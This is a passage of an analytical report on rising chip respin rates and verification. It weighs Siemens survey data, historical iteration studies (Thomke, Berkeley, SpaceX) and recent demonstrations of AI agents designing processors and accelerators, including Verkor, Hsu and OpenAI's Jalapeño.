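FPGA teams can fix an escaped bug by loading a new file, so an escape is usually less serious for them than a respin, though it can still be expensive. *Verification is eating the schedule*, a blog post from Sigasi, which sells design-checking software, notes that a fix in markets such as aerospace can require validating the product again.

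Siemens found that verification took an average of 49% of project time on fixed chips and 51% on FPGAs, which can be reprogrammed. The release rule in the theory of testing implies that teams with fixed chips should check much more than teams with reprogrammable ones. But the Siemens figures are shares of project time, and a fixed-chip project is usually larger, so the same share can mean far more checking. Many FPGAs also go into products where a failure is dangerous. In the 2024 reports that Sigasi summarises, 63% of FPGA projects followed a safety standard, against 44% of fixed-chip projects.

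### What goes wrong

Logic and functional flaws, where the circuit computes the wrong thing, have remained the leading cause of respins. SemiWiki reported that they accounted for about half of the failures in the 2022 survey. That year, 76% of projects needed a respin. Perfect RTL would have prevented at most about half of those respins, raising first-silicon success from 24% to about 62%. The real gain would have been smaller, since many respins had more than one cause.

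Analogue circuits, which handle continuously varying signals such as a sensor's voltage, account for a large part of the rest. In the 2020 survey, problems with tuning them contributed to 41% of respins, a sharp increase, and the 2022 survey repeated the result. Siemens found the problem in almost every manufacturing process, including those at 150 nanometres and above. The newest processes, at 7 nanometres and below, accounted for only about 16% of cases. An AI pipeline that writes only digital RTL does not address these faults.

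Design errors are the most common root cause of the logic flaws, and participants also often blame specifications that were wrong, incomplete or changed during the project. Schirrmeister said that 70% of respins in the 2024 survey came from design errors due to changes in the specification. His figure combines two causes that Siemens lists separately, so it is hard to separate misunderstandings from ordinary mistakes. This matters for AI because cheaper simulation helps mainly with ordinary mistakes.

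The causes have also become more varied. Clarke's *Survey shows continued decline in first-time-right IC design* reports that in the 2024 survey, logic errors were stable or falling as a share of respins, while errors in yield (the proportion of manufactured chips that work), reliability, safety and security were rising. The 2026 participants also reported problems with firmware, power, clocking and timing. Siemens' *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes chips in which each block is correct and the software starts up properly in emulation, but the finished product fails because of how its parts interact under real conditions.

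Ashish Darbari, whose company Axiomise specialises in formal verification, told Semiconductor Engineering that in the first two or three weeks of a project, his engineers keep finding error cases that designers mishandled because they ran out of time. He sells this service, so he has a reason to stress what others miss. But if he is right, some bugs escape because teams skipped checks they knew how to do, and cheap AI labour could help with those checks.

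### How much of the decline is real

Up to its 2022 survey, Siemens recruited participants from industry lists, including the membership of its own training site, Verification Academy. From 2024, it used a commercial sample provider, and participants had to show relevant experience. *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution*, published by Siemens, therefore warns against exact comparisons between results from before and after the change. It adds that the new method seems to have brought in more people responsible for whole systems. These people may count a respin for a firmware or packaging problem that an engineer who checks RTL would never have heard about.

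The two reports that Siemens published on the 2024 survey say that its 597 participants came from industry lists, but their accounts contradict each other. The later account is probably correct, because it is more detailed and is meant to explain the change, but the contradiction is a reason for caution.

Siemens considers 2024 and 2026 the clearest comparison because it recruited participants the same way both times, but the two samples may still differ considerably. Sigasi reports that 65% of FPGA projects used at least one embedded processor in 2024, and in 2026 the figure was 98%. For fixed chips, it rose from 84% to 97%. FPGA design is unlikely to have changed that much in two years. More likely, the 2026 participants worked on different kinds of products, or the 2024 figures were too low because many people skipped some questions. Siemens acknowledges that skipped questions were a problem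 in 2024 but says that in 2026 no question was skipped by more than about 10% of participants.

Siemens also reports particularly strong participation in the 2026 survey from people working on processors, graphics chips and AI accelerators. Mentor Graphics' *2020 Wilson Research Group Functional Verification Study* (2020) shows that participants that year were spread fairly evenly across small, medium and large designs (Mentor was Siemens EDA's earlier name). The new mix may not explain the lower success rate, because in the 2014 and 2016 surveys smaller designs were less likely than larger ones to work first time. Whether that still holds for today's accelerators is unclear.

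The survey results all depend on what participants report about their own projects. An engineer may not know how many times the company remade a chip, or may count a metal-only change as a respin when a colleague would not. Foster has written about the standard risks in such surveys. Siemens lists them as an unrepresentative sample, bias from people who don't reply, and bias from the sponsor.

Siemens, the survey's sponsor, sells verification software, and an alarming failure rate helps to sell it. Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* moves from the 14% figure to the company's Questa One product, and eeNews Europe's *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success* includes praise from Questa One's customers. As precautions, Siemens left its sales team's customer list out of the 2024 sample and had Wilson Research Group carry out the survey, though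 Siemens staff wrote the questions and analysed the answers. Siemens had the same commercial interest during the years when the figure stayed near 30%, so that interest doesn't readily explain a sudden fall.

Planned respins are a more serious problem for anyone who reads the success rate as a measure of skill. Large companies now design chips for their own data centres, often one-off designs that aim for the highest performance, and Semiconductor Engineering reports that they budget for a respin. The survey counts a chip as a failure even if the team taped out early to test a risky idea on real silicon and always meant to revise it. That team may have made a sensible choice if what it learned was worth the delay and the money spent on masks.

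The evidence for a real decline is stronger than the evidence for its size. The figure fell from 32% to 24% under the old recruitment method and from 14% to 5% under the new one, and two such drops would be quite a coincidence if nothing had happened in the industry. But because the recruitment method changed, the overall fall from 32% to 5% doesn't show that chip teams became six times worse between 2020 and 2026.

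### Whether AI has helped or harmed

The 2026 survey was the first in the series to report in detail on AI in verification. In Siemens' *AI in Functional Verification*, 82.8% of the 604 participants said they used AI beyond pilot projects, but only 9.0% said it was broadly integrated across their verification work. They used it most for finding the causes of faults, writing tests and measuring how much of a design the tests had covered. The benefits they mentioned most were higher productivity and faster debugging. Their main obstacles were connecting AI to existing tools, getting good data and trusting the results.

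"AI" here includes older machine-learning and optimisation methods as well as language models, so the survey can't show how many teams let an agent write or repair RTL. Comparisons with earlier years are also unreliable. SemiWiki reports that 21% of fixed-chip projects and 17% of FPGA projects used AI or data mining in 2022, but that question left out features built into purchased tools.

Timing is one reason to doubt that rising AI use caused the decline in first-silicon success. The fall to 24% appeared in the 2022 survey, before AI agents could have affected chip projects. In the 2026 survey, participants described the AI in their current workflow, but their answers about spins must concern chips that had already come back from the factory. A chip that had already been through a respin began its design a year or more earlier, with much weaker AI than its team had when it answered the survey.

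AI could also help every team that uses it even as success rates keep falling. Suppose AI lets a team catch half of the faults it used to miss, but its new chip has three times as many faults. The team would then miss one and a half times as many as before. Teams with difficult projects may also adopt AI first, which would make AI users look worse than other teams even if AI helped them.

Brian Bailey argues in Semiconductor Engineering's *Tape-Out Failures Are The Tip Of The Iceberg* that AI has done harm indirectly, because demand for AI chips has forced teams to deliver much more in the same time with the same tools, and companies that don't make AI chips feel pressure to hurry as well. When readers objected, he conceded that the survey doesn't identify a cause and suggested that cost-cutting during an industry slowdown might also have contributed. Foster, whose employer sells design tools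 that include AI, replied that AI in such tools already saves useful amounts of time in sorting bugs and choosing which tests to run.

Matt Graham of Cadence told Semiconductor Engineering that companies that used to make one chip every 18 months now make four or five a year, without hiring four times as many people. This fits Bailey's account. If AI makes each engineer faster and the company responds by starting more chips, the time saved does not go into checking. Foster adds that carmakers, cloud companies and consumer brands have started designing their own chips without the experience of established chipmakers, and that some are used to shipping first and patching later.

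All these explanations are plausible, but Foster says the study doesn't establish that AI accelerators, embedded processors, safety requirements or any other single factor caused the decline. It also provides little evidence on whether AI tools helped or harmed. To find out, someone would have to compare similar projects from the same period with and without AI, and Siemens calls its own comparisons between groups of users only directional. Similarly, the 2024 survey shows fewer respins at companies that use formal verification, but this may be because those companies have larger budgets and more experienced staff.

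### Thomke's comparison of reprogrammable chips and ASICs

*Managing Experimentation in the Design of New Products* (Thomke, 1998) comes closer to a fair comparison, though it examines iteration rather than AI. It compares similar design projects that used either ASICs or electrically programmable logic devices, simpler relatives of today's FPGAs. The programmable devices let designers build a working prototype, find a fault and reprogram the chip.

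Teams using reprogrammable chips built many prototypes. Teams using ASICs put more effort into getting the design right before building a prototype, because each one was slow and expensive to make. The ASIC projects took 2.2 times as many person-months, and Thomke attributed over 43% of the difference to the way the teams experimented.

A project that took 10 person-months with a reprogrammable chip would thus have taken 22 with an ASIC. Of the 12 extra person-months, a little over 5 came from the teams' strategy and nearly 7 from everything else. If strategy had been the only difference, the ASIC project would have taken about 15 person-months, or 1.5 times as much effort rather than 2.2 times.

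Thomke began with a field study at one technology company in Massachusetts and then collected questionnaires from hundreds of designers across the United States, according to INFORMS's *Get It Wrong the First Time, Says Harvard Professor* (1998). The sample was good-sized, but the designers reported on their own projects and were not randomly assigned a type of chip. Teams had good reasons to choose a reprogrammable chip if they had a small design, an uncertain specification or a short production run, and to choose an ASIC if they needed speed or a low price per unit. The ASIC projects may therefore have been harder from the start, even where the two products looked alike.

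An ASIC team also had to prepare its design for manufacture and work out how the factory would test each chip, which a team buying ready-made programmable chips could leave to the supplier. Tasks like these probably account for some of the remaining 57% of the gap. Person-months also don't include the price of each unit. If a programmable chip costs $20 more than an ASIC, a company that sells a million products pays an extra $20 million in exchange for easier development.

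Thomke concluded that teams should switch from simulation to prototypes once an hour with a prototype finds more faults than an hour of simulation, rather than as early as possible. Simulation finds faults quickly at first, when there are many, and then finds fewer and fewer. Some designers switched too early because they had used up the time set aside for simulation, and rivalry between simulation and prototype teams made good decisions harder.

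Since Thomke's study, FPGA prototypes have given ASIC teams some of the quick iteration that only the programmable projects had, and programmable chips have become far more complex. Siemens' 2024 FPGA report describes teams that do little checking and hurry to the laboratory, an approach it says worked for simpler FPGAs but is increasingly impractical for today's. That year, 87% of projects had escapes, which is consistent with that view, though Siemens has a commercial reason to recommend more checking. Thomke's result is probably best read as evidence that real prototypes save effort when a design is small enough for engineers to see quickly what went wrong.

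### Whether late fixes cost more in software

People who contrast hardware with software usually assume that late corrections are expensive in both and much more so in hardware. For software, this belief comes mostly from Boehm's 1981 book, where he reported that on large projects a mistake in the requirements could cost around 100 times as much to correct after delivery as at the start. Later work in the field often treated this as a law.

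Menzies, Nichols, Shull and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, looked for the effect in 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. The teams followed the Team Software Process, in which engineers record how long they spend on each task and when each fault entered and left the design. Menzies and colleagues found no consistent or substantial increase in the time taken to resolve faults that had survived through several phases, although these should have taken much longer if Boehm's rule were general. They suggested that the effect might be a historical relic that still occurs in certain kinds of projects.

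Both findings could be correct. In the 1970s, a late correction might have meant revising paper documents, waiting for time on a shared computer and sending tapes to every customer. Version control and automated tests have removed much of that work. The teams in the later study were unusually disciplined because their method requires early reviews and careful records. A less careful team might have spent longer on late fixes. Because the records came from developers, they are a better guide to how many hours a repair takes than to what customers lose before a fault is fixed.

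Both sets of data are limited because they compare faults found early with different faults found late, since no project fixes the same fault twice. Faults found late may be subtler, which would make late fixes look expensive even if the delay itself added no cost. Late testing may also turn up many trivial faults, which would make late fixes look less expensive.

Mask prices and factory delivery dates show that late fixes to chips are expensive, without relying on Boehm's chart. There is less evidence about the stages before tape-out, because the usual charts came from software. The cost of a fix might rise steadily through a chip project, or stay fairly flat and then jump at tape-out. If it stays flat until then, an AI pipeline can make many early mistakes at little extra cost, provided that it finds them before the masks are made.

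### Berkeley's repeated tape-outs

Some hardware teams have iterated quickly with manufactured prototypes. *An Agile Approach to Building RISC-V Microprocessors* (Lee, Waterman, Cook and colleagues, 2016) describes 11 processor tape-outs in five years at the University of California, Berkeley, on 28- and 45-nanometre processes. Small teams completed designs in months. RISC-V is an open instruction set, which anyone can use without paying for a licence.

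The Berkeley engineers first designed a simple processor that a factory could manufacture, then added features in later versions, rather than specifying a complete product at the start. They wrote the designs in Chisel, a language for writing programs that generate circuits, so an engineer could change a setting, such as the size of a memory, and produce new RTL without rewriting the old code. Improvements to these generators carried over to every later chip.

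Most of their iterations never reached a factory. The teams tested changes in software simulation and on FPGAs, then ran the design through the full set of tools to produce a layout. They used the term "tape-in" for a layout that could have gone to the factory but didn't. Each tape-in showed whether the design met its timing and fitted the available area, and the teams rehearsed the process several times this way before the real tape-out.

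The manufacturing was affordable because the chips were small, used older processes and did not need their own masks. At Europractice's 28-nanometre price, 11 of the smallest orders would cost about €117,000, far less than a single mask set for that process. Berkeley's chips were larger than the smallest order, so this understates their cost, but the chip company STMicroelectronics donated manufacturing for some of them. Graduate students also did much of the design work, for far less than industry wages.

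A research chip can also be useful with faults that would be unacceptable in a product. If one feature doesn't work, the team can measure the rest, publish what it learned and correct the fault next time. The team doesn't have to deliver 100,000 working units to a customer or show that the chip will last ten years in a hot car. Some of the work did lead to products. Three of the paper's authors founded SiFive, which sells processor designs, but its customers usually pay for the tape-outs of the chips that contain those designs.

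The pace was fast only by hardware standards. Eleven tape-outs in five years averages one every five and a half months, and because the chips belonged to several overlapping series, designers got results from silicon for each series less often than that. At 2 or 3 nanometres, even small tape-outs would be hard to afford this often without a shared run.

### SpaceX's destroyed prototypes

Rockets are a stronger test of the idea that hardware can iterate fast, because each one is large and a failure usually destroys it. SpaceX developed its Starship rocket by building and flying many unfinished prototypes. Between December 2020 and March 2021, it flew four upper-stage prototypes to about ten kilometres and lost all four, three during flight or landing and one in an explosion minutes after touching down. The next one landed safely in May 2021. The complete rocket first flew in April 2023 and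 exploded after about four minutes. On the fifth flight, in October 2024, the launch tower caught the returning booster.

SpaceX made its prototypes cheap in ways that chip companies can't easily copy. It switched from carbon fibre to stainless steel, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, told *Popular Mechanics* in 2019 that steel cost $3 a kilogram and carbon fibre $135. Workers welded the early vehicles together in tents and open yards. A change to the next vehicle might need new drawings and different welds, but nothing like a new mask set. Workers were often building the next prototype before the current one flew.

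Each uncrewed flight also produced a lot of data. Sensors sent back measurements until the vehicle broke up, so engineers could often identify the fault even when there was little left to examine. SpaceX experimented even more cheaply with its older Falcon 9 rocket. Customers had already paid for the launch, and SpaceX practised landings with the booster once it had done its job. Other companies would have thrown that booster away, so a crash cost SpaceX little. After several failures, SpaceX landed one in December 2015.

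The Starship programme was expensive even though its vehicles were cheap. Musk said in 2023 that SpaceX expected to spend about $2 billion on it that year. Few companies can spend that much on a product that isn't yet earning money, and SpaceX itself nearly ran out of money in 2008, when its first three Falcon 1 rockets had failed and it could afford only one more attempt. The fourth rocket reached orbit, but if it had failed, people might now cite SpaceX as a warning against building too early. Companies that took the same approach and went bankrupt get less attention, which makes the method look safer than it is.

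Failures also affected other people. The first full Starship flight broke up the concrete under its launch pad and threw debris over the surrounding area. The Federal Aviation Administration, which licenses American launches, required 63 corrective actions, and the second flight came almost seven months later. Engineers could have built another rocket sooner than they could get permission to fly it. In January and March 2025, two more vehicles broke up and dropped debris near the Caribbean, and airliners had to divert or wait.

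SpaceX flew its full Starship rocket 11 times between April 2023 and October 2025, or about once every three months. That is unusually often for a rocket of that size, but the gap between flights is about as long as the wait for a small batch of chips. Even with very large budgets and a willingness to lose rockets, SpaceX got so few results from complete flights that its engineers still needed simulation and tests of separate parts to decide what to fly next.

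*The Practice of Project Management in Product Development*, a study of small and medium technology companies that make physical products, describes firms that get only a limited number of design, build and test cycles and must invest in specialised tooling relatively early in development.

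## Demonstrations of AI systems designing chips and other products

The industry surveys don't report separately on projects in which AI agents did most of the design work, so the evidence on them comes from demonstrations, usually described by the people who built the system. Some demonstrations ended with a layout that no factory has made, one with a design running on an FPGA board, and a few with a working chip.

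The first manufactured examples date from 2023. *Chip-Chat*, by Blocklove, Garg and Karri of New York University and Pearce of the University of New South Wales, describes how an engineer designed a small 8-bit processor in conversation with GPT-4, which wrote the Verilog. The team sent the design to a shared manufacturing run at 130 nanometres. In the project now called QiMeng, a group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences used a program without a language model, which built up the processor's logic from examples of inputs and correct outputs. The program designed a 32-bit RISC-V processor in about five hours, and the manufactured chip ran Linux at roughly the speed of Intel's 80486SX from 1991.

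In both projects, people still did much of the work around the RTL. The 2026 demonstrations cover more of the process, from a short written requirement to a finished layout.

### From 219 words to a processor layout

Verkor's Design Conductor started from a 219-word requirement for a processor that runs the basic 32-bit RISC-V instructions plus multiplication and works on up to five instructions at once, each at a different stage. The processor had to average no more than 1.5 clock cycles per instruction and run at 1.6 gigahertz if possible. Design Conductor also had to use the specified layout software and check its work against Spike, the reference model.

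The pipeline first produced a design proposal, which set out what each stage would do and when the processor would need to pause or cancel an instruction. Agents then reviewed the proposal before anyone wrote RTL. For the multiplier, an agent traced seven situations one clock cycle at a time, including a multiplication next to a jump. It approved the design but raised two major and three minor concerns.

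The RTL was written next, in separate modules that each had to pass their own tests before the work moved on. The pipeline then joined the modules, ran test programs on the whole processor, and compared its stored values and memory accesses with Spike's. To trace the jump fault described earlier, an agent converted the recorded signals into a table and wrote short Python scripts to search it.

Once the test programs passed, the pipeline worked on making the processor faster. The layout tools reported which signals arrived late, and the pipeline rewrote the RTL to shorten their paths. It also built complete layouts of several versions of the processor, some of which lost two clock cycles whenever the program jumped, while others lost one. The one-cycle version has to do more work in a single cycle, which could have forced a slower clock, but the finished layout showed that it was fast enough.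 Trying both was practical because each layout required only computer time.

After 12 hours, the best version ran at 1.48 gigahertz, 7.5% below the goal of 1.6. It scored 3261 on CoreMark, a standard program for measuring the speed of small processors. Krishna and colleagues compare this to the Celeron SU2300, an old Intel laptop chip. They stopped the run after a set amount of computing, so the pipeline might have got closer to the goal with more time.

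The paper describes the layout as ready for tape-out, but no factory could manufacture it because it uses ASAP7. This academic design kit imitates a 7-nanometre process so that researchers can practise without a manufacturer's confidential data. A real chip would need a new layout made with a manufacturer's kit, followed by that manufacturer's sign-off checks. The reported area leaves out the caches, the fast memories that a processor needs beside it. The paper's title describes the processor as able to run Linux, but the test programs named in the paper are CoreMark and MD5, which calculates checksums. The requirement doesn't include interrupts or memory protection, which Linux normally relies on.

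Some of the pipeline's mistakes came from treating hardware as software. Most lines of Verilog describe circuits that work at the same time, but the models sometimes read them as steps that run one after another. One agent tried to speed up the chip by reducing the number of lines that depended on each other, which doesn't necessarily shorten the path a signal takes. The models also made poor architectural choices. They often began with a slow arrangement for passing results between stages, and once, when the design missed its timing, the pipeline began adding stages to it instead of looking for a simpler cause.

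These mistakes wasted time but did little lasting harm, because the timing tools exposed them. A gap in the specification, such as the missing limit on cycles per instruction described earlier, is more dangerous because no tool reports an error. Krishna and colleagues found that every requirement had to be precise and measurable, and concluded that experienced architects would have to keep guiding the system.

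### An accelerator in 80 hours

Some people in the industry objected that the models had probably seen open-source RISC-V processors in training, which would make the task easier. Krishna and colleagues reject the objection, but the main design in their second paper is a better test. Design Conductor 2.0, which used models released in April 2026, built an accelerator called VerTQ for TurboQuant, a method that compresses the data a language model stores about the text it has already processed. Google had published the mathematics of TurboQuant, but Krishna and colleagues knew of no hardware that implemented it.

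The pipeline received about a page of instructions, the TurboQuant papers and an existing implementation of the method. In roughly 80 hours, it chose an architecture, wrote and tested the RTL, and produced a layout for a large FPGA. The design has 5,129 arithmetic units. The FPGA consists of four pieces of silicon joined by slow connections. The pipeline fitted the design onto three of the pieces and used few connections between them.

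The pipeline also found a serious fault in its own work. VerTQ approximates exponentials with a polynomial, and the error was too large for some inputs, so the pipeline replaced the polynomial with a more accurate one.

Finding such faults is harder in VerTQ than in a processor, where any difference from Spike is a mistake. VerTQ uses less precise numbers than the reference program to save space, so its results differ slightly even when the circuit is correct. Agents had to trace each difference to its cause and decide whether it was acceptable rounding or a fault. Most were acceptable. If an agent mistakes a fault for rounding, no failed test will remain to reveal it.

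To test the complete system, the pipeline simulated VerTQ with data from all 36 layers of a language model, but only 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) of text, because Verkor had few simulation servers. Krishna and colleagues suggest that better equipment might allow 32,000 tokens, about 500 times as many. A simulation this short could not reveal a fault such as a counter that overflows after 1,000 tokens. An FPGA could run much longer tests, but the paper stops at the FPGA layout and describes no run on a board.

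The paper's three other designs are an encryption circuit, a 32-bit floating-point adder and an addition to a network switch. The pipeline tested the adder on 918,000 cases, a mixture of random numbers and known difficult ones. That is thorough for a small circuit, but two 32-bit inputs have about 18 billion billion combinations. If all the cases had been random, the chance of finding a fault that affects one input pair in a billion would have been less than 0.1%.

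The amount of human guidance varied. For the switch, engineers specified details such as the width of a counter and the number of adders. For the encryption circuit and the adder, engineers saw some results and then sent further messages that changed the target chip or the clock speed. The pipeline did a great deal of work between these messages.

Human review was the main bottleneck. The only remedy Krishna and colleagues found was for designers to set limits on speed, power and size before the pipeline starts. This reduces surprises, but someone still has to examine the finished design. The pipeline could also be slow at simple tasks. It sometimes took 20 minutes to tell a user how many floating-point units a design contained, because it kept rechecking the code. At other times it proposed complicated RTL changes when a different setting in the layout tools would have been enough.

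### A cheap repetition and a test on a real board

Verkor keeps much of its system secret, so other people can't repeat its experiment exactly. Hsu (2026), in *From Natural Language to a 1.55 GHz Verified GDS on ASAP7*, came close to Verkor's result with publicly available tools. Hsu had no institutional affiliation, worked on one workstation, and used Anthropic's Sonnet model through a $200-a-month subscription. Four runs took 2 hours and 34 minutes in total and would have cost $9.80 if the tokens had been bought separately.

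The runs produced two processors at 130 nanometres, a simple one and a five-stage one, both at 100 megahertz. Hsu then moved the five-stage design to ASAP7, where it reached 1.50 gigahertz on the first attempt and 1.55 after tuning. Each version passed all 40 standard RISC-V tests, including in a simulation of the gates after layout. The ASAP7 design had a slightly faster clock than Verkor's processor, but was simpler because it had no multiplication instructions.

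Hsu's slower layouts are closer to a real chip than the fast one because they use the 130-nanometre process of an actual factory, SkyWater. Fabricating one square millimetre at IHP, on a similar generation of process, costs at least a hundred times as much as the tokens for all four runs, and the chip takes weeks to arrive.

An FPGA lets designers test a chip design on physical hardware after simulation and before manufacture. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation*, Itoh and Kadomoto (2026) gave AI agents access to an FPGA board while the agents developed a processor. The agents extended a simple design into one that handles up to three instructions per clock cycle and can run them out of order. A human set the goals, suggested the main directions, approved the work and decided when to stop. GPT models or Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 planned and reviewed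 the work, and a smaller Qwen model implemented it.

The records show 115 simulations, 40 FPGA implementations and 4 runs on the board for three changes that became part of the final processor. An implementation turns the RTL into a file that the FPGA can load. The agents produced 29 candidate designs for these changes, of which 27 went through simulation, 6 reached an FPGA implementation and 2 ran on the board. This pattern is similar to the one recommended in the theory of testing, which is to run many cheap tests and a few expensive ones. The records leave out changes the team abandoned, so they can't be used to calculate how often an agent's idea fails.

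Two runs on the board led the agents to reject a new branch predictor they had added, a circuit that guesses whether the program will jump. It had saved clock cycles in a test of 10 rounds of CoreMark, but over 8,000 rounds on the board, the new version needed 10% more cycles than the old one. A full simulation gave the same cycle count more than three hours later.

Another agent then traced the slowdown to round 238. A different circuit, which controls when memory reads wait for earlier writes, had become stuck making reads wait and could not adjust. The agents compared several corrections and chose one that needed no extra storage. The processor still calculated the right answers, so comparing its results with a reference model would not have revealed the problem. The short speed test ended 228 rounds too early to detect it.

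A full CoreMark test of the final design took 3.9 hours in simulation but 24.5 minutes on the FPGA, including the implementation. If the FPGA file already existed, the test took less than half a minute. However, the test covers only 11 seconds of the processor's operation, and detecting a fault that appears after a day of use would require a much longer run.

The final processor ran at 130 megahertz and scored 5.61 CoreMark per megahertz. That was 12% more than NaxRiscv, the best open-source design in Itoh and Kadomoto's comparison, but the processor used more than twice as much of the FPGA's logic. Itoh and Kadomoto also cite an earlier system, ChatCPU, that reportedly took a RISC-V processor to tape-out. None of the 2026 processor projects described here had reached that stage.

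### Jalapeño, an AI-assisted chip in silicon

OpenAI's Jalapeño, an accelerator for running language models, has been manufactured. TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* describes it as jointly developed with Broadcom and made on TSMC's 3-nanometre process. Agents did not design it alone, so it is evidence about AI working alongside experienced engineers.

OpenAI's figure of nine months from initial design to tape-out has become the best-known claim about the project. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, an article for SemiAnalysis, give about 16 months, counted from the first hiring in the middle of 2024. They date the tape-out to November 2025. ServeTheHome (2026) reported a timeline from OpenAI's conference talk that puts the architecture concept in late 2024. All three figures can be right, because they start at different points:

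| Starting point | Approximate date | Time to tape-out | Time to planned first use |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hiring | mid-2024 | 16 months | 30 months |
| Architecture concept | late 2024 | about a year | about two years |
| Initial design, as OpenAI counts it | February 2025 | 9 months | 22 months |

The date in the last row is nine months before the tape-out, and the last column assumes that OpenAI starts using the chip in December 2026, as planned. The choice of end point matters as much as the choice of starting point. OpenAI's June announcement gives nine months from design to "production", which must mean tape-out, since the company was still testing engineering samples at the time. The design stage was very fast, but the project as a whole was less unusual. Krishna and colleagues give 18 to 36 months for bringing a leading-edge design to market, and Jalapeño falls within that range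 from any of the three starting points.

OpenAI's engineers did the core design and Broadcom contributed specific knowledge, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026). OpenAI credits Broadcom with silicon implementation and networking technology. Celestica worked on the boards and racks. Silicon implementation usually means turning RTL into a layout that a factory can print, which is a large part of what Verkor's pipeline is meant to do on its own. It isn't clear how much of the layout work agents did.

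More is known about what AI did on OpenAI's side. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) describes models that explored possible implementations, shortened design and verification cycles, and improved the arithmetic circuits. Shan and colleagues report that, by OpenAI's figures, AI helped shrink the matrix engine, which does most of the multiplication, by 10% and the units that process many numbers at once by 8%. Because these changes improved existing blocks, they are fairly easy to check against the originals.

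Futurum's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* reports that Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware programme, said at a Synopsys event that engineers routinely start hundreds of agents to work overnight on verification, timing and area. The agents read the tools' logs, look for the cause of a problem and adjust the settings. Ho also said the work is much less straightforward than writing code. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that it was applying the same approach to AMD's hardware, and it tested its models on designing a RISC-V core from a specification.

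The nine-month schedule can't be credited entirely to AI. Shan and colleagues see it as proof that AI speeds up chip design, but they also mention heavy spending, pragmatic decisions and a very strong team. OpenAI also started from scratch, so it had no older software to support. There is no similar project that did the same work without AI, so nobody can tell how long Jalapeño would otherwise have taken.

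### First silicon and deployment

The first samples worked, and by June 2026 they were running language models in the laboratory at the intended speed and power. In August, OpenAI reported that Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak as the Nvidia systems it was compared with, on three publicly available models. Shan and colleagues watched some of the tests in OpenAI's laboratory and confirmed that the chip's answers to a set of mathematics problems were about as accurate as those from Nvidia's chips. But OpenAI supplied all the numbers, and Shan and colleagues did not run their own full set of tests. They also considered Nvidia's newer Rubin chip a fairer comparison than the ones OpenAI had chosen.

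By then, nine months had passed since tape-out, but OpenAI says it had spent only about three of them working with actual silicon. That leaves about six months for manufacturing and packaging. According to ServeTheHome's timeline, OpenAI's software was running on the chip in early 2026, so the wait may have been shorter.

Whether Jalapeño counts as a first-silicon success depends on which version goes into production. All the published results came from the first version, A0, but a second version, B0, was already in the factory in August. Shan and colleagues expect B0 to do about 25% more work per watt. B0 also records more of what happens inside the chip, which helps engineers find faults. Nothing in their account suggests that A0 had a fault serious enough to require B0. If OpenAI ships only B0, however, the project would fall among the 95% that needed a respin by the Siemens survey's measure,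 even though the first chip ran real models within months of arriving.

Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* reports that the chips ran at a clock speed of 1.70 gigahertz in the laboratory and that OpenAI planned to raise it to 1.80.

OpenAI said in August that it was still qualifying the chip for production and planned to begin deploying it by the end of 2026. Shan and colleagues expected output to grow gradually during 2027, with most of it late in the year. The Information's *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its ‘Jalapeño’ AI Chips in SB Energy* reports talks about a data centre with about 300 megawatts of the chips. A pair of racks holds 128 chips and draws about 160 kilowatts, so 300 megawatts would supply around 240,000 chips if nothing else used the power.

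A bug escape could then affect a very large number of chips. OpenAI would have an advantage over a company that sells its chips, because it would run them itself and control the software. Like the washing-machine manufacturer described earlier, it could avoid some faulty instructions by changing its own code. But it could do little about chips that wear out too early, a problem that months of laboratory tests may not reveal. Shan and colleagues report that OpenAI planned to collect reliability data with data-centre partners until January.

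### Agents from the design-software companies

Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, the three largest makers of chip-design software, now sell agents that operate their tools. Cadence's ChipStack AI Super Agent, announced in February 2026, writes RTL and tests, plans and runs verification, and tries to correct the faults it finds. Cadence claims productivity gains of up to ten times on these tasks. Synopsys sells agents under the name AgentEngineer, and Siemens has added agents to Questa One, its verification product.

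These companies make the tools that most chip teams use for sign-off, whereas Verkor's and Hsu's chip layouts came from open-source software. An agent with commercial tools could therefore take a design closer to tape-out. Its success would still depend on the customer's specification and the tests. The figure of "up to" ten times describes the best case for one task.

Cadence has also announced what it calls Level 5 autonomy, a term that follows the scale for self-driving cars, where Level 5 means a car that needs no driver on any road. By analogy, a Level 5 design system would complete its task without an engineer stepping in. The level describes how work is divided between people and machines, not how reliable the system is, so a system could work without human help and still produce a chip that needs a respin.

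### Circuit boards and mechanical parts

Circuit boards are better than chips for testing a design in physical form, because a small batch costs hundreds or thousands of dollars and arrives within days or weeks. In December 2025, Quilter, which sells board-layout software, presented a small Linux computer with 843 components. The company's AI had laid out the boards, and the computer started on the first attempt. Quilter said the project took about 40 hours of engineers' time, compared with an estimate of more than 400 for layout by hand.

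The AI's task was to place the components and draw the connections. Engineers had already chosen the components and decided how to connect them, so the project did not test whether an AI pipeline can turn a requirement into a complete product. It did produce a working physical object, which is further than Verkor's designs got.

In mechanical design, the company Leap 71 test-fired a 3D-printed copper rocket engine in June 2024. Its software, Noyron, generated the engine's shape from a description of the required performance. Noyron uses rules and physical models written by engineers, rather than a language model that tries designs and revises them based on errors. An earlier example is NASA's evolved antenna, which flew on three small satellites in 2006. A program generated thousands of bent-wire shapes in simulation, repeatedly keeping the best and altering them.

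These examples needed no mask set or steel mould. A 3D printer can make one engine or antenna design almost as easily as another, so a failed design would have cost little beyond the part and the test. A product made in steel moulds would be harder to develop this way, because a failed design could require a new mould.

### How often such systems fail

The projects reached very different stages, even though reports often describe all of them as AI designing hardware.

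| Project | Work done by people | Furthest stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-Chat | Guided the model in conversation | Manufactured chip |
| QiMeng's first processor | Supplied the examples and tools | Manufactured chip, ran Linux |
| Design Conductor 1.0 | Wrote the requirement | Simulation and layout with an academic kit |
| Design Conductor 2.0, VerTQ | Wrote a page of instructions | Simulation and FPGA layout |
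| Hsu's processors | Set up the runs | Gate-level simulation after layout |
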